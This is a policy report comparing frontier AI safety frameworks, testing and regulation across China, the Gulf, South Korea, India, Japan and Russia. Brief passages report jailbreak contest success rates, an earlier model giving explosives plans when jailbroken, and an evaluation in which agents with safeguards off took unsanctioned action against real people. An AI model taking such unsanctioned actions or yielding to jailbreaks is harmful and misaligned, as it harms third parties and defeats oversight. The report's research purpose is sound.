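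The objection casts doubt on rankings of developers much more than on the concern about open weights, because Z.ai's filters, however good, would not cover a copy of GLM-5.2 on someone else's server. CAISI tried only prompts, so its results, if anything, understate how easily people could misuse such a copy.

Smaller choices in testing also change the scores. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint evaluation later that month. In Concordia's first report, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of harmful prompts on one biology test, but only 15% did so on another. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a security score of 46.58 in July, a more negative assessment than CAISI's. F5 sells security products, which gives it a reason to stress weaknesses, but it also ran different attacks from CAISI's.

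American models also fail some of these tests. F5 Labs gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93.08 but Elon Musk's Grok 4.3 only 16.25, far below GLM-5.2. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a November contest in which people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models. Their attempts succeeded most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the American chipmaker Nvidia (11.4%), and least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%). Loss of control has also occurred with an American model. AISI disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber evaluations. The agents were running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off.

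The national averages therefore hide large differences between developers. The American lead in safeguards comes mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, so knowing which countries Grok 4.3 and GLM-5.2 came from would tell a customer little about how their safeguards compare.

### Where Chinese and foreign testers agree

Concordia AI's first monitoring report supports that last point, since it singled out the Claude and GPT families for resisting jailbreaks. This is the best answer to the claim that CAISI's rankings are merely political, because Concordia AI is based in Beijing, has no stake in American prestige, and reached much the same result with its own tests.

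The two sides also agree that open-weight models are weak on biology. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that open-weight and closed models had similar safety scores overall, but open-weight models did notably worse on biological risks. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models also suggested this weakness. One reason may be that downloaded models lack the filters that Concordia found helped DeepSeek most in biology.

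FAR.AI in America and Concordia in Beijing both found that DeepSeek's safeguards broke down under deliberate attack. The rates they reported are not comparable, because they tested different versions and measured different things. Another group of Chinese researchers, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), tested more than twenty leading models in *ForesightSafety Bench* and reported widespread weaknesses.

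The clearest disagreement is over what counts as a safety failure. CAISI treats political censorship in a Chinese model as a defect, while Concordia leaves it out of its risk areas and Chinese regulators require companies to control political content. More censorship could therefore improve a model's standing with Chinese regulators and worsen its CAISI evaluation, without making the model any more or less useful to someone planning an attack.

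## Have Gulf developers adopted these practices?

One Gulf developer, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, has published the frontier safety framework it promised in Seoul. The framework came out on time, in February 2025, and was more detailed than those of most Western companies. G42 has disclosed much less about how it applies the framework, and its first progress report contained no results from tests for biological or cyber risks. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, made the same promise but had published no framework by December 2025. The United States has strong leverage over Gulf developers because it controls their supply of advanced chips. So far it has used that leverage mainly to protect the chips and the models stored on them, and much less to influence how developers test models.

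### What G42 promised

G42 signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024 and published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit set as the deadline. In its announcement, G42 (2025) said it had help shaping the framework from METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. G42 started with possible dangers in biology, cybersecurity and autonomous operation, then worked with both organisations to narrow the list based on how much harm a capability could do and how feasible it was to measure. Passages quoted by Stelling and colleagues show that two dangers remained.

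| | Biological threats | Offensive cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or helps to design new and much more damaging ones | The model automates powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage |
| Preliminary tests | Public question sets such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio; separate tests for models trained on DNA, proteins or chemicals | Public tests such as Cybench and eyeballvul |
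| In-depth tests | Comparison with experts on questions about weapons; if possible, safe laboratory experiments with and without the model's help | Attempts to break into secured targets in a safe environment |

G42 pairs these thresholds with two sets of safeguards, each with four levels. Deployment levels protect against misuse by the model's users, and security levels protect against theft of its weights. A model needs Level 2 in both before it reaches either threshold. At deployment Level 2, even a determined user should not be able to get weapons advice reliably. G42 lists real-time monitoring, prompt filters and detection of unusual behaviour as ways to achieve this. At security Level 2, criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups should be very unlikely to obtain the weights. G42 must restrict the model's release if it cannot achieve the deployment level, and must stop developing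 the model's capabilities further if it cannot achieve the security level.

On paper, these rules bar G42 from publishing the weights of a model that has crossed a threshold, although G42's summary does not spell this out. Security Level 1 allows open-source release, but Level 2 cannot, because anyone can download an open-weight model, including the people Level 2 is meant to keep out. This is stricter than DeepSeek's policy, which does not rule out open release even in its top tier. The restriction may become inconvenient, because G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). If such a model could automate serious cyberattacks, G42 would have to keep it closed or change the framework.

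The higher levels are much less developed. G42 has not linked Levels 3 and 4 to any capability, and promises to define the next threshold only after a model has reached the first. Security Levels 3 and 4 also have almost identical stated aims, since both are meant to withstand state-backed attempts at theft. The tests lack pass marks. G42 names LAB-Bench, for example, but not the score that would cause concern, so an outsider who saw a result could not tell whether the company should have acted on it.

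The framework sets no threshold for chemical or nuclear weapons, or for loss of control. G42's announcement listed "autonomous decision-making risks" among the subjects of its thresholds, but in the framework G42 writes only that it "may" add a threshold for autonomous operation later.

### How the framework compares

SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks, by Stelling and colleagues, placed G42 third. The overall score is the average of four equally weighted areas.

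| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |

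The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the G42 document it graded, which may have biased the ranking. One of the 65 criteria rewards companies for having outsiders check their analysis of risks, and G42 received half marks on it for consulting METR and SaferAI. Those marks add only about one percentage point to G42's total under the study's weights, so they do not explain its third place. It is harder to rule out bias in the choice of criteria. SaferAI presumably based its advice to G42 on the same ideas it later turned into criteria, which would favour G42 over a company that had managed its risks well in some other way.

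G42 ranks as high as it does because of its governance score. On the other three areas alone, it would average about 20% and fall to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23% each. Within governance, it scored 90% for having a risk committee of managers and 90% for involving external auditors, the highest scores any company received on either measure. It received the auditor score for promising to hire auditors, before any had started work. It scored zero for oversight by its board of directors.

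METR compared the same twelve policies with a simpler check, looking for nine common elements in each. Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and G42 had all nine. METR had also advised G42, but anyone can repeat the check by reading the documents.

### What G42 has done since

In its announcement, G42 named a four-member Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee compliance and respond to incidents. All four worked for the company: its chief responsible AI officer, head of technology risk, general counsel and head of responsible AI. Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, led the board and was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that develops language models. He was therefore responsible both for building models and for checking that they were safe.

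By October 2025, when G42 published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the board had become a committee that also reviews other sensitive uses of AI. The committee assesses frontier projects before development starts, and a project does not proceed if its team cannot reduce an excessive risk. G42 described the executive council above the committee as "ready to actively engage", which suggests that the council had not yet done much. G42 had given itself six months to set up governance, and eight months had passed by then.

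The external audits were also still to come in October 2025, when G42 wrote that it "will conduct" them. It had promised annual audits that February, so the first would have been due by about February 2026. That month, G42's *Publications* page listed no audit report and no second version of the framework, and the framework's own page showed no newer version in May 2026. G42 may have commissioned an audit and kept it private, but the framework earned its high marks partly for the accountability that audits were supposed to provide.

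The October report gives more information about G42's procedures than about its models. G42 requires both manual and automated red-teaming, keeps a register of the models it is developing, and says that 92% of its full-time staff have completed basic training on AI risks. It also describes two public leaderboards, one ranking models on clinical tasks and the other on Arabic writing. None of this shows whether a G42 model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. The company was still adding information about responsible AI to its model cards, which had mainly covered technical details.

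In February, G42 had announced something closer to a published dangerous-capability test, the X-Risks Leaderboard, which was meant to compare models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology using tests built at Inception. The October report leaves it out when describing the company's evaluation work. On the five-step scale, G42 has clearly made a pledge and written a framework. There is some evidence that it tests its models, though not specifically against its two thresholds. It has not tied any known release decision to a test result.

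### Other developers in the Gulf

When G42 published its framework, Cabral suggested in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* that it could serve as a model for others. None had followed by December 2025, when METR still counted twelve published policies and G42's was the only one from the Gulf.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government research institute best known for its Falcon family of open-weight models, is the clearest case of an unkept promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists TII as one of six signatories of the Seoul Commitments without a framework, alongside Mistral, Inflection AI and the three Chinese signatories. TII may think its models are too weak to pose severe risks. If so, it could have mostly kept its promise by publishing a short policy explaining how it reached that conclusion and what would change it.

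TII and G42 are both based in Abu Dhabi, operate under the same government and signed the Seoul commitments, so neither the Emirati political system nor the summit can explain why only G42 published a safety framework. Domestic rules are also an unlikely cause, because the Emirati ethics guidelines that G42 cites set out broad priorities such as fairness, transparency and safety, and TII operates in the same country. Unlike TII, G42 has a large American investor, a data-centre business that depends on American chips, and two foreign advisers who knew how to write such a framework.

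Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, builds language models, some with G42. It did not sign the Seoul Commitments. Its more visible contribution to safety has been research and evaluation. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi-based LibrAI creates LLM leaderboard for AI safety* describes a public ranking of models by LibrAI, a company that the university supports. In 2025 MBZUAI also founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation with Microsoft and G42 to promote responsible AI in the Middle East and the Global South, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Such work gives the region people who know how to test models, but, as with Shanghai AI Laboratory, testing other developers' models is different from having rules for one's own releases.

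Saudi Arabia's Humain is a state-owned company that develops Arabic models and builds data centres. It launched in May 2025, a year after the Seoul summit, so the summit's deadline did not apply to it. In December 2025, it was not among the twelve companies with a safety framework. It is relevant here mainly because it depends on the same American chips as G42.

### Chips in exchange for security

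Gulf states have the money and energy for very large data centres, but the best chips for them are American designs that need a US export licence. US officials mainly fear that the chips, or access to them, could reach China, and that someone could steal valuable models from a foreign data centre. The licence requirement gives these officials unusual influence, because they can set conditions before a Gulf company has the hardware to train a frontier model.

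Microsoft's investment in G42 was an early example. Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) describes G42 as overseen by the country's national security adviser, which helps to explain why both governments took an interest in a commercial deal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drew up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Despite the agreement's name, the governments are not parties to it.

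Microsoft (2024) called the agreement binding and the first of its kind. Both companies committed to comply with American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. According to the trade site Unlock BC, the safeguards included removing telecoms equipment from Chinese companies such as Huawei.

Access to chips was still uncertain in February 2025, when G42 published its framework. That month, Smith warned that the Biden administration's export rules would make allied countries worry about their supply. The National (2025) reported in July that a new agreement, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, had largely removed that concern. The Trump administration said that guarantees against diversion of American technology had been crucial to the deal.

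The approvals came in stages, starting with Microsoft's. By early November 2025, Microsoft had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the UAE and expected to ship about 60,400 more, according to the news aggregator Particle News. The US had not yet approved direct sales to G42. Later that month, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's more advanced GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

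| Arrangement | Duties on hardware, access and weights | Duties on model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-G42 agreement, April 2024 | Binding standards for cybersecurity and export controls | A binding but broadly worded standard for responsible AI |
| US-UAE partnership, 2025 | Guarantees against diversion of American technology | None announced |
| Approvals for Microsoft's UAE data centres, 2025 | Strict cybersecurity and physical safeguards | None announced |
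| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | None announced |

Only the Microsoft agreement falls in the right-hand column. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft commits $15.2B to accelerate UAE's AI future* lists responsible AI as one of its three subjects, but the term is very broad. G42's own responsible AI programme covers privacy, discrimination and environmental impact as well as frontier risks. A company could do a lot of work on responsible AI without checking whether its model helps with cyberattacks.

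In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the same number of chips, although G42 had a safety framework and Humain was not known to have one. A framework was evidently not a requirement for approval, but it may have helped G42 informally by making the company look like a responsible partner.

Securing a model's weights both protects American technology and keeps a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. G42's framework is strongest in this area. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for matching its thresholds to clear security aims, the highest score among the twelve frameworks, and 50% for doing the same with deployment. This is consistent with American concerns having influenced the document but doesn't prove it, because METR and SaferAI would probably have stressed weight security anyway.

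### Why G42 moved early

The order of events suggests that G42 wanted American trust. It signed the Seoul Commitments five weeks after announcing the Microsoft deal, and published its framework while its future supply of chips was in doubt. The announcement of the framework also mentions G42's partnerships with the American companies Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. There is no public evidence that any of these companies, or an American official, asked for the framework. But G42 hopes to run data centres for foreign customers, and a document showing that it takes security seriously would obviously be useful for that.

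A more sceptical explanation is that G42 gave up little by adopting the framework. A developer can easily promise to stop developing a dangerous model if none of its models is close to being dangerous, and G42 was not among the leading developers in 2025. METR has written an example policy for companies in this position. It lets a developer treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk if the model is less capable overall than the frontier models of early 2024, scores well below frontier models and human experts on inexpensive tests for dangerous capabilities, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. G42 adopted a fuller framework with four levels of safeguards, although a page of such checks might have been enough for its language models.

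The framework did have something to apply to, and the sceptical view goes too far if it implies otherwise. G42 included models trained on DNA, proteins and chemicals, which METR's simpler policy would set aside for further evaluation. Such a model might help an expert design something harmful even if it were useless at general conversation. The cyber threshold has also become easier to reach, because open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 are only months behind the best closed models at hacking. A company could acquire a capable model by adapting someone else's weights rather than training a frontier model itself.

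Both explanations are probably right. G42 had more to gain from American trust than most developers did, and it could promise restraint when the promise would rarely limit what it did. Its larger business may now be running computers for others, where the framework offers less protection than it might seem to. When an American developer runs its model in a G42 data centre, G42 can guard the weights, but the developer decides what to test for and when to release the model.

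## What do developers in South Korea, Japan, India and Russia do?

Naver, a South Korean internet company, is the only developer in these four countries known to have published a framework for severe risks, and its 2026 version removed most of the provisions on those risks. South Korea also has a law on frontier AI, but when it took effect the government believed that no existing model was powerful enough to fall under it. Indian developers have published some safety work, mainly on refusals, bias and Indian languages. There is much less evidence on Japan and Russia.

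### Naver's two frameworks

Naver's *AI Safety Framework* is dated 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul summit and almost eight months before the deadline that signatories had accepted. Naver has edited the text at least once since then, because the copy now online names as its manager a centre that the company founded in March 2026. The framework covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. Naver defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and its main example of misuse is the development of biochemical weapons.

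Naver aimed to evaluate its most capable systems for loss-of-control risk every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold, which it would estimate from the computing power used in training. Reaching the sixfold threshold would trigger only a test, and it would rarely bring one forward, because performance would have to increase that much in under three months. Naver did not name the tests or say what result would be alarming.

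For misuse, Naver classified systems by whether their purpose was general or special and by how much they needed safeguards. Special-purpose systems with a high need for safeguards were marked "Do not deploy". The rule is clear, but without a measure of "high", Naver could always put a system in a milder category. METR found that Naver's policy specified how often to run evaluations but not when to halt development.

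The new version, Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), came out on 7 July 2026. Naver now calls the first one a "beta".

| | 2024 framework | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, especially its most capable models | Services, which may combine several models |
| Severe risks named | Loss of control, biochemical weapons | None, though "life and physical safety" could include them |
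| Timing of tests | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before launch for the riskiest services, then continuing, with no set interval |
| Response to the highest risk | Do not deploy | An impact assessment before launch and further evaluation afterwards |
| Final decision | The board or its risk management committee | The same |

Naver has made some improvements. The centre founded in March 2026 works only on AI safety, and the company says it will seek advice from independent experts and publish regular progress reports. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports that Naver had already used the new review process for AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June. Looking at services also makes sense, because a company that combines its own models with other developers' can create risks that no test of a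 single model would reveal.

A review of a shopping assistant will not show whether the model behind it could help someone make a pathogen. Naver has not said whether the quarterly evaluations continue. The new version also lacks the thresholds that the Seoul Commitments call for. Naver appears to have dropped the approach in its 2024 text, so a company that used that text as a guide to Naver's practice could be copying something Naver no longer does.

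Naver gives three reasons for the change: its strategy of building AI into existing services, the growing use of several models together, and new policy, including South Korea's AI Basic Act. The new policy probably shaped the text most directly. Naver's top risk category covers services in areas the act calls "high-impact", such as healthcare, hiring and lending. The act's separate rules for frontier models applied to none of Naver's models, so they gave the company little reason to keep its older provisions.

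### Samsung and the other Korean developers

Samsung Electronics also signed the Seoul Commitments, but METR lists its *AI Safety Framework* separately from the twelve frameworks. The five-page document covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung describes using model cards, testing each model on public benchmarks for problems such as toxicity and bias, and red-teaming in four phases, with a second assessment to check that developers have fixed what the testers found. The document sets no thresholds and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

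Samsung says in *AI Ethics* that publishing the framework fulfilled the Seoul AI Business Pledge, another promise it made in May 2024. That may well be true, but Samsung still has to meet the Seoul Commitments, which require a framework focused on severe risks. It could argue that models small enough for a phone are nowhere near dangerous, but it does not do so in its framework.

South Korea's largest models now come from companies that did not sign at Seoul. LG AI Research has built K-EXAONE 2.0, with 750 billion parameters, and SK Telecom has built A.X K1, with 519 billion. Both companies take part in a government project to develop "sovereign" foundation models. *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026), LG AI Research's report on an earlier K-EXAONE, includes safety among its eight headline results, alongside mathematics and coding, with a score of 96.1 on the KGC-Safety test. Publishing a safety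 score with the model is better than most Chinese developers have done, but a single score cannot replace a dangerous-capability evaluation.

KT, a telecoms company, has published safety tests that others can use, including one for models that handle images as well as text. Edaily reports that KT expects developers to use it before launching services and in red-teaming.

### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials called its safety duties for frontier models the first in the world. The duties apply only to a model that meets all three of these conditions, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim:

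- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it
- it uses cutting-edge technology
- it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights (other summaries add life and safety)

The first condition alone excludes most models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. SK Telecom's *A.X K1, Korea's first 500B hyperscale AI model, passes Phase 1 evaluation* compares the model with DeepSeek-V3.1, which has a similar number of parameters in use at a time (37 billion for DeepSeek-V3.1). A model with 37 billion parameters in use would need about 450 trillion training tokens to reach the limit, whereas the Indian developer Sarvam used 16 trillion and 12 trillion for its two main models.

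A developer whose model did qualify would have substantial duties, which *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by Eichen, describes using the government's guidelines, which are not legally binding. The developer must identify risks throughout the model's life, drawing on red-teaming and past incidents. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams must assess those risks and update the assessment every quarter. The developer must reassess a risk after taking measures to reduce it. It must report a safety incident, which can include loss of control, to the science ministry within 24 hours, and follow up within seven and 15 days. Someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model in a way that changes its risks may take on the same duties.

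Much of this resembles a Western safety framework, and the quarterly interval matches the one Naver chose in 2024. But the duties Eichen describes set no level of risk at which a developer must stop, so a company could carefully assess a danger, document it, report it and still release the model.

Enforcement is also weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), or roughly a fiftieth of the maximum for a single violation of California's law. The government can fine a company only if it has ignored a corrective order, and has promised a grace period of at least a year (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Lawyers differ on how much the grace period covers. Eichen writes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during it, while Shin & Kim say it covers these orders too and expect investigations only in exceptional cases, such as a loss of life.

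Officials told reporters in January that they believed no model in South Korea or abroad met all three conditions. They may judge newer American models differently, but the act was unlikely to change how Korean developers test their current models.

Some legislators want to close this gap. On 3 August 2026, ten members of the National Assembly, led by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, proposed letting the state designate and manage models that pose a serious danger to national security or public safety. A designation based on danger instead of computing power could cover a model like GLM-5.2, which is good at hacking and easy to download. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the act introduced in about six weeks, several of them about other matters, such as labels on AI-generated content.

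### Testing by the Korean government

More safety work has happened at the Korea AI Safety Institute than under the law. The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* page cites AI assistance with chemical or biological weapons and AI evasion of human oversight as examples of risks that need national attention. These concerns are close to those in Western frameworks. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, some of them for hacking ability.

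None of those tests took place before a model's release. South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for companies to hand over unreleased models, whereas five American developers were giving their government early access. Tests after release can still lead a developer to improve its safeguards or withdraw an online service, but they come too late for an open-weight model such as A.X K1.

Few of the findings are public either. The ministry cited one published evaluation of a commercial model, Kakao's Kanana. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* identifies the model as Kanana Essence 1.5, which handles more than one type of input, and says the evaluators used their own tools. Kakao cooperated with a third-party evaluation, but the available summaries do not make clear whether the evaluators tested for severe risks.

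### India

Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, has explained its safety work more fully than any other Indian developer. The company says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained both models from scratch in India, on computers provided under the government's IndiaAI Mission. To make them safer, it collected examples of general and India-specific risks, used automated red-teaming to find prompts that got past the models' refusals, and trained the models on safe answers to those prompts. An internal specification "inspired by public frontier model constitutions" guided the work.

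That phrase is unusually direct evidence of diffusion. A constitution here is a document that sets out how a model should behave, and Anthropic uses the word for its own. Because the documents were public, Sarvam could borrow the idea without a summit, a foreign customer or a government order. However, it borrowed a way of training a model to behave well, and has not described any test of what its models could do for an attacker. Its benchmark tables cover mathematics, coding, reasoning and agentic tasks, but not safety.

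Such tests would serve some purpose for models of this size. Sarvam 105B scored close to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 on several benchmarks, and the original R1 could produce plans for explosives when jailbroken. Sarvam has also published the weights of both its models. The need for testing will grow if the company builds its planned model with more than a trillion parameters, which Kanchwala describes in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

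Other published tests of Indian models also concentrate on refusals, bias and language. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that Evon v3.3 scored 86.5% on IndicSafe, a set of 5,965 examples in 12 Indian languages. On a test of social bias, training had made the model more likely to give a definite answer, which helped when the question contained enough information but led to more stereotyped answers when it did not. The developers warn that "safety scores are not a deployment guarantee".

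In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), outside testers compared five models, including an earlier Sarvam model with 24 billion parameters. All five refused every directly harmful request in the multilingual test, so the test showed no difference between them. Jailbreaks were harder to resist; Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, scored 60% on them.

India's February 2026 summit did little to turn developers towards severe risks. On 19 February the government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which both Indian and leading foreign companies joined. The Indian participants were Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The companies made two voluntary promises, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). They will publish anonymous,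 aggregated data on how people use their systems, to help researchers study jobs and productivity, and they will improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures.

The second promise is somewhat relevant to misuse, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer hardly tested. But companies can keep the promise by measuring only whether their models are useful and accurate in Hindi or Odia. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that risks including loss of control were "discussed in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" and then left out of the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about such risks, was more positive and hoped the commitments would lead to binding agreements.

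The omission reflected a change in the summits. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes how their focus moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park in 2023 to the practical effects of AI in New Delhi. An Indian company that joined the process in 2026 therefore faced a much weaker demand than Naver had in 2024.

Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of the Indian developer Sarvam, has warned that rogue actors could misuse powerful systems and has called for stronger cybersecurity and regulation. Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks* also reports that the government is developing a safety and governance framework under the IndiaAI Mission.

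### Japan

As chair of the G7 in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process. Developers that follow its voluntary code of conduct are expected to consider chemical, biological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking and self-replicating models. In 2025, Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank were among the companies that answered the first questionnaire on how they apply the code. Companies can answer in general terms without reporting results for any model, so taking part is closer to making a pledge than to publishing a test.

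Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, and the institute has issued guides to evaluation and red-teaming. It advises developers but does not license their models. South Korea's science ministry told Money Today that Japan had published no government evaluations of commercial models. The ministry was arguing that its own institute was exceptional, and its remark did not cover private tests or what the companies themselves publish. It is unclear how far Japanese developers test for severe risks.

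### Russia

Russia's two best-known developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex, an internet company that makes YandexGPT. Both signed a voluntary national code of ethics for AI in 2021. Most of the code covers topics such as human oversight and discrimination. It also encourages developers to cooperate in preventing threats from general-purpose AI as capable as people, and says the state should control the use of such systems. The code came two years before the first Western safety framework, so Russian concern about powerful AI cannot simply have been copied from those frameworks.

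Russian developers have lost many of their Western contacts. The United States imposed sanctions on Sber after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Yandex's Dutch parent company sold its Russian business in 2024. A Russian developer could not easily hire an American evaluator as G42 did, but it can still read published frameworks and download open tests. If Sber or Yandex now tests whether its models give help with pathogens, the practice probably came from published science or independent concern, not from Western partners. It is not established whether either company runs such tests, or whether the state tests their models for such dangers.

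### Does the type of government matter?

Democracy explains little of the variation in developers' safety frameworks. Of the three democracies in this section (South Korea, Japan and India), only South Korea is known to have a developer with a framework for severe risks. G42, based in the authoritarian United Arab Emirates, has a stricter framework than the current one at South Korea's Naver.

Developers seem more likely to sign a pledge that their own government sponsored. Naver and Samsung signed the commitments that the South Korean government helped launch in Seoul, Indian companies signed commitments in New Delhi, and Japanese companies took part in the Hiroshima process. None of the 20 companies that METR lists in connection with the Seoul Commitments is Japanese, Indian or Russian. G42 and Zhipu are exceptions, since they signed in Seoul but are not Korean. The pattern still suggests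 that what a developer promises depends partly on what its government cared about when drafting the pledge.

| Country | Type of government | Main developers | Highest step shown for severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Democracy | Naver, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Kakao, Samsung | Written framework (Naver, 2024), since weakened |
| Japan | Democracy | NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, SoftBank | Pledge, through the Hiroshima process; later steps not established |
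| India | Democracy | Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Soket | None established; the New Delhi pledge covers other subjects |
| Russia | Authoritarian | Sber, Yandex | Pledge, in general terms (2021 ethics code); later steps not established |

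## What does the Chinese state require of developers?

A company must test a chatbot and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. The tests are detailed, but they mostly concern what the chatbot says. No binding Chinese rule is known to require developers to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack, or whether it could escape human control. Beijing covers those dangers in voluntary guidance. In October 2026 it also proposed export controls on advanced AI, though these are only partly about safety.

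### Registering a chatbot

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in mainland China goes through roughly these steps:

1. It collects training data from lawful sources and checks samples for illegal or harmful content.
2. It assesses the safety of the service. The measures require this of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost every public chatbot.
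3. It applies to the CAC's provincial office, submitting the assessment along with its user agreement, blocked keywords and test questions. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national CAC.
4. It separately files basic information about its algorithm, under rules from 2022.
5. Once the service is running, it labels AI-generated content and handles complaints. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

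A company that builds on a model someone else has registered usually follows a shorter provincial procedure. The CAC counted 302 services that had completed the full process by the end of 2024. Developers can commission a third party to do the safety assessment but do not have to, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The measures apply only to services offered to the public in China. A company can train a powerful model and let its own staff use it without registering it under the measures. It is also doubtful whether uploading weights to a foreign download site counts as a service to the Chinese public. Internal use and open-weight release, two of the situations that matter most for severe risks, may therefore fall outside the rules. The CAC still has leverage over most leading developers because they run public chatbots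 in China.

### What the tests measure

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out the tests in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard with much the same approach took effect in November 2025. Both are formally recommendations, but regulators judge applications against them, so a company that wants approval has little choice but to follow them.

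The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaking business secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, damage to reputation, loss of privacy |
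| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

The company writes its own questions, draws a random sample from them and counts the results.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
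| Questions the chatbot should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Suppose a company uses the minimum samples. Its reviewers accept 930 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers (93%), and the chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%). Both results pass. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15, so the company has to make it less cautious and test it again. The questions in this last test cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether will fail, and one that passes has to discuss these subjects in a way the reviewers accept.

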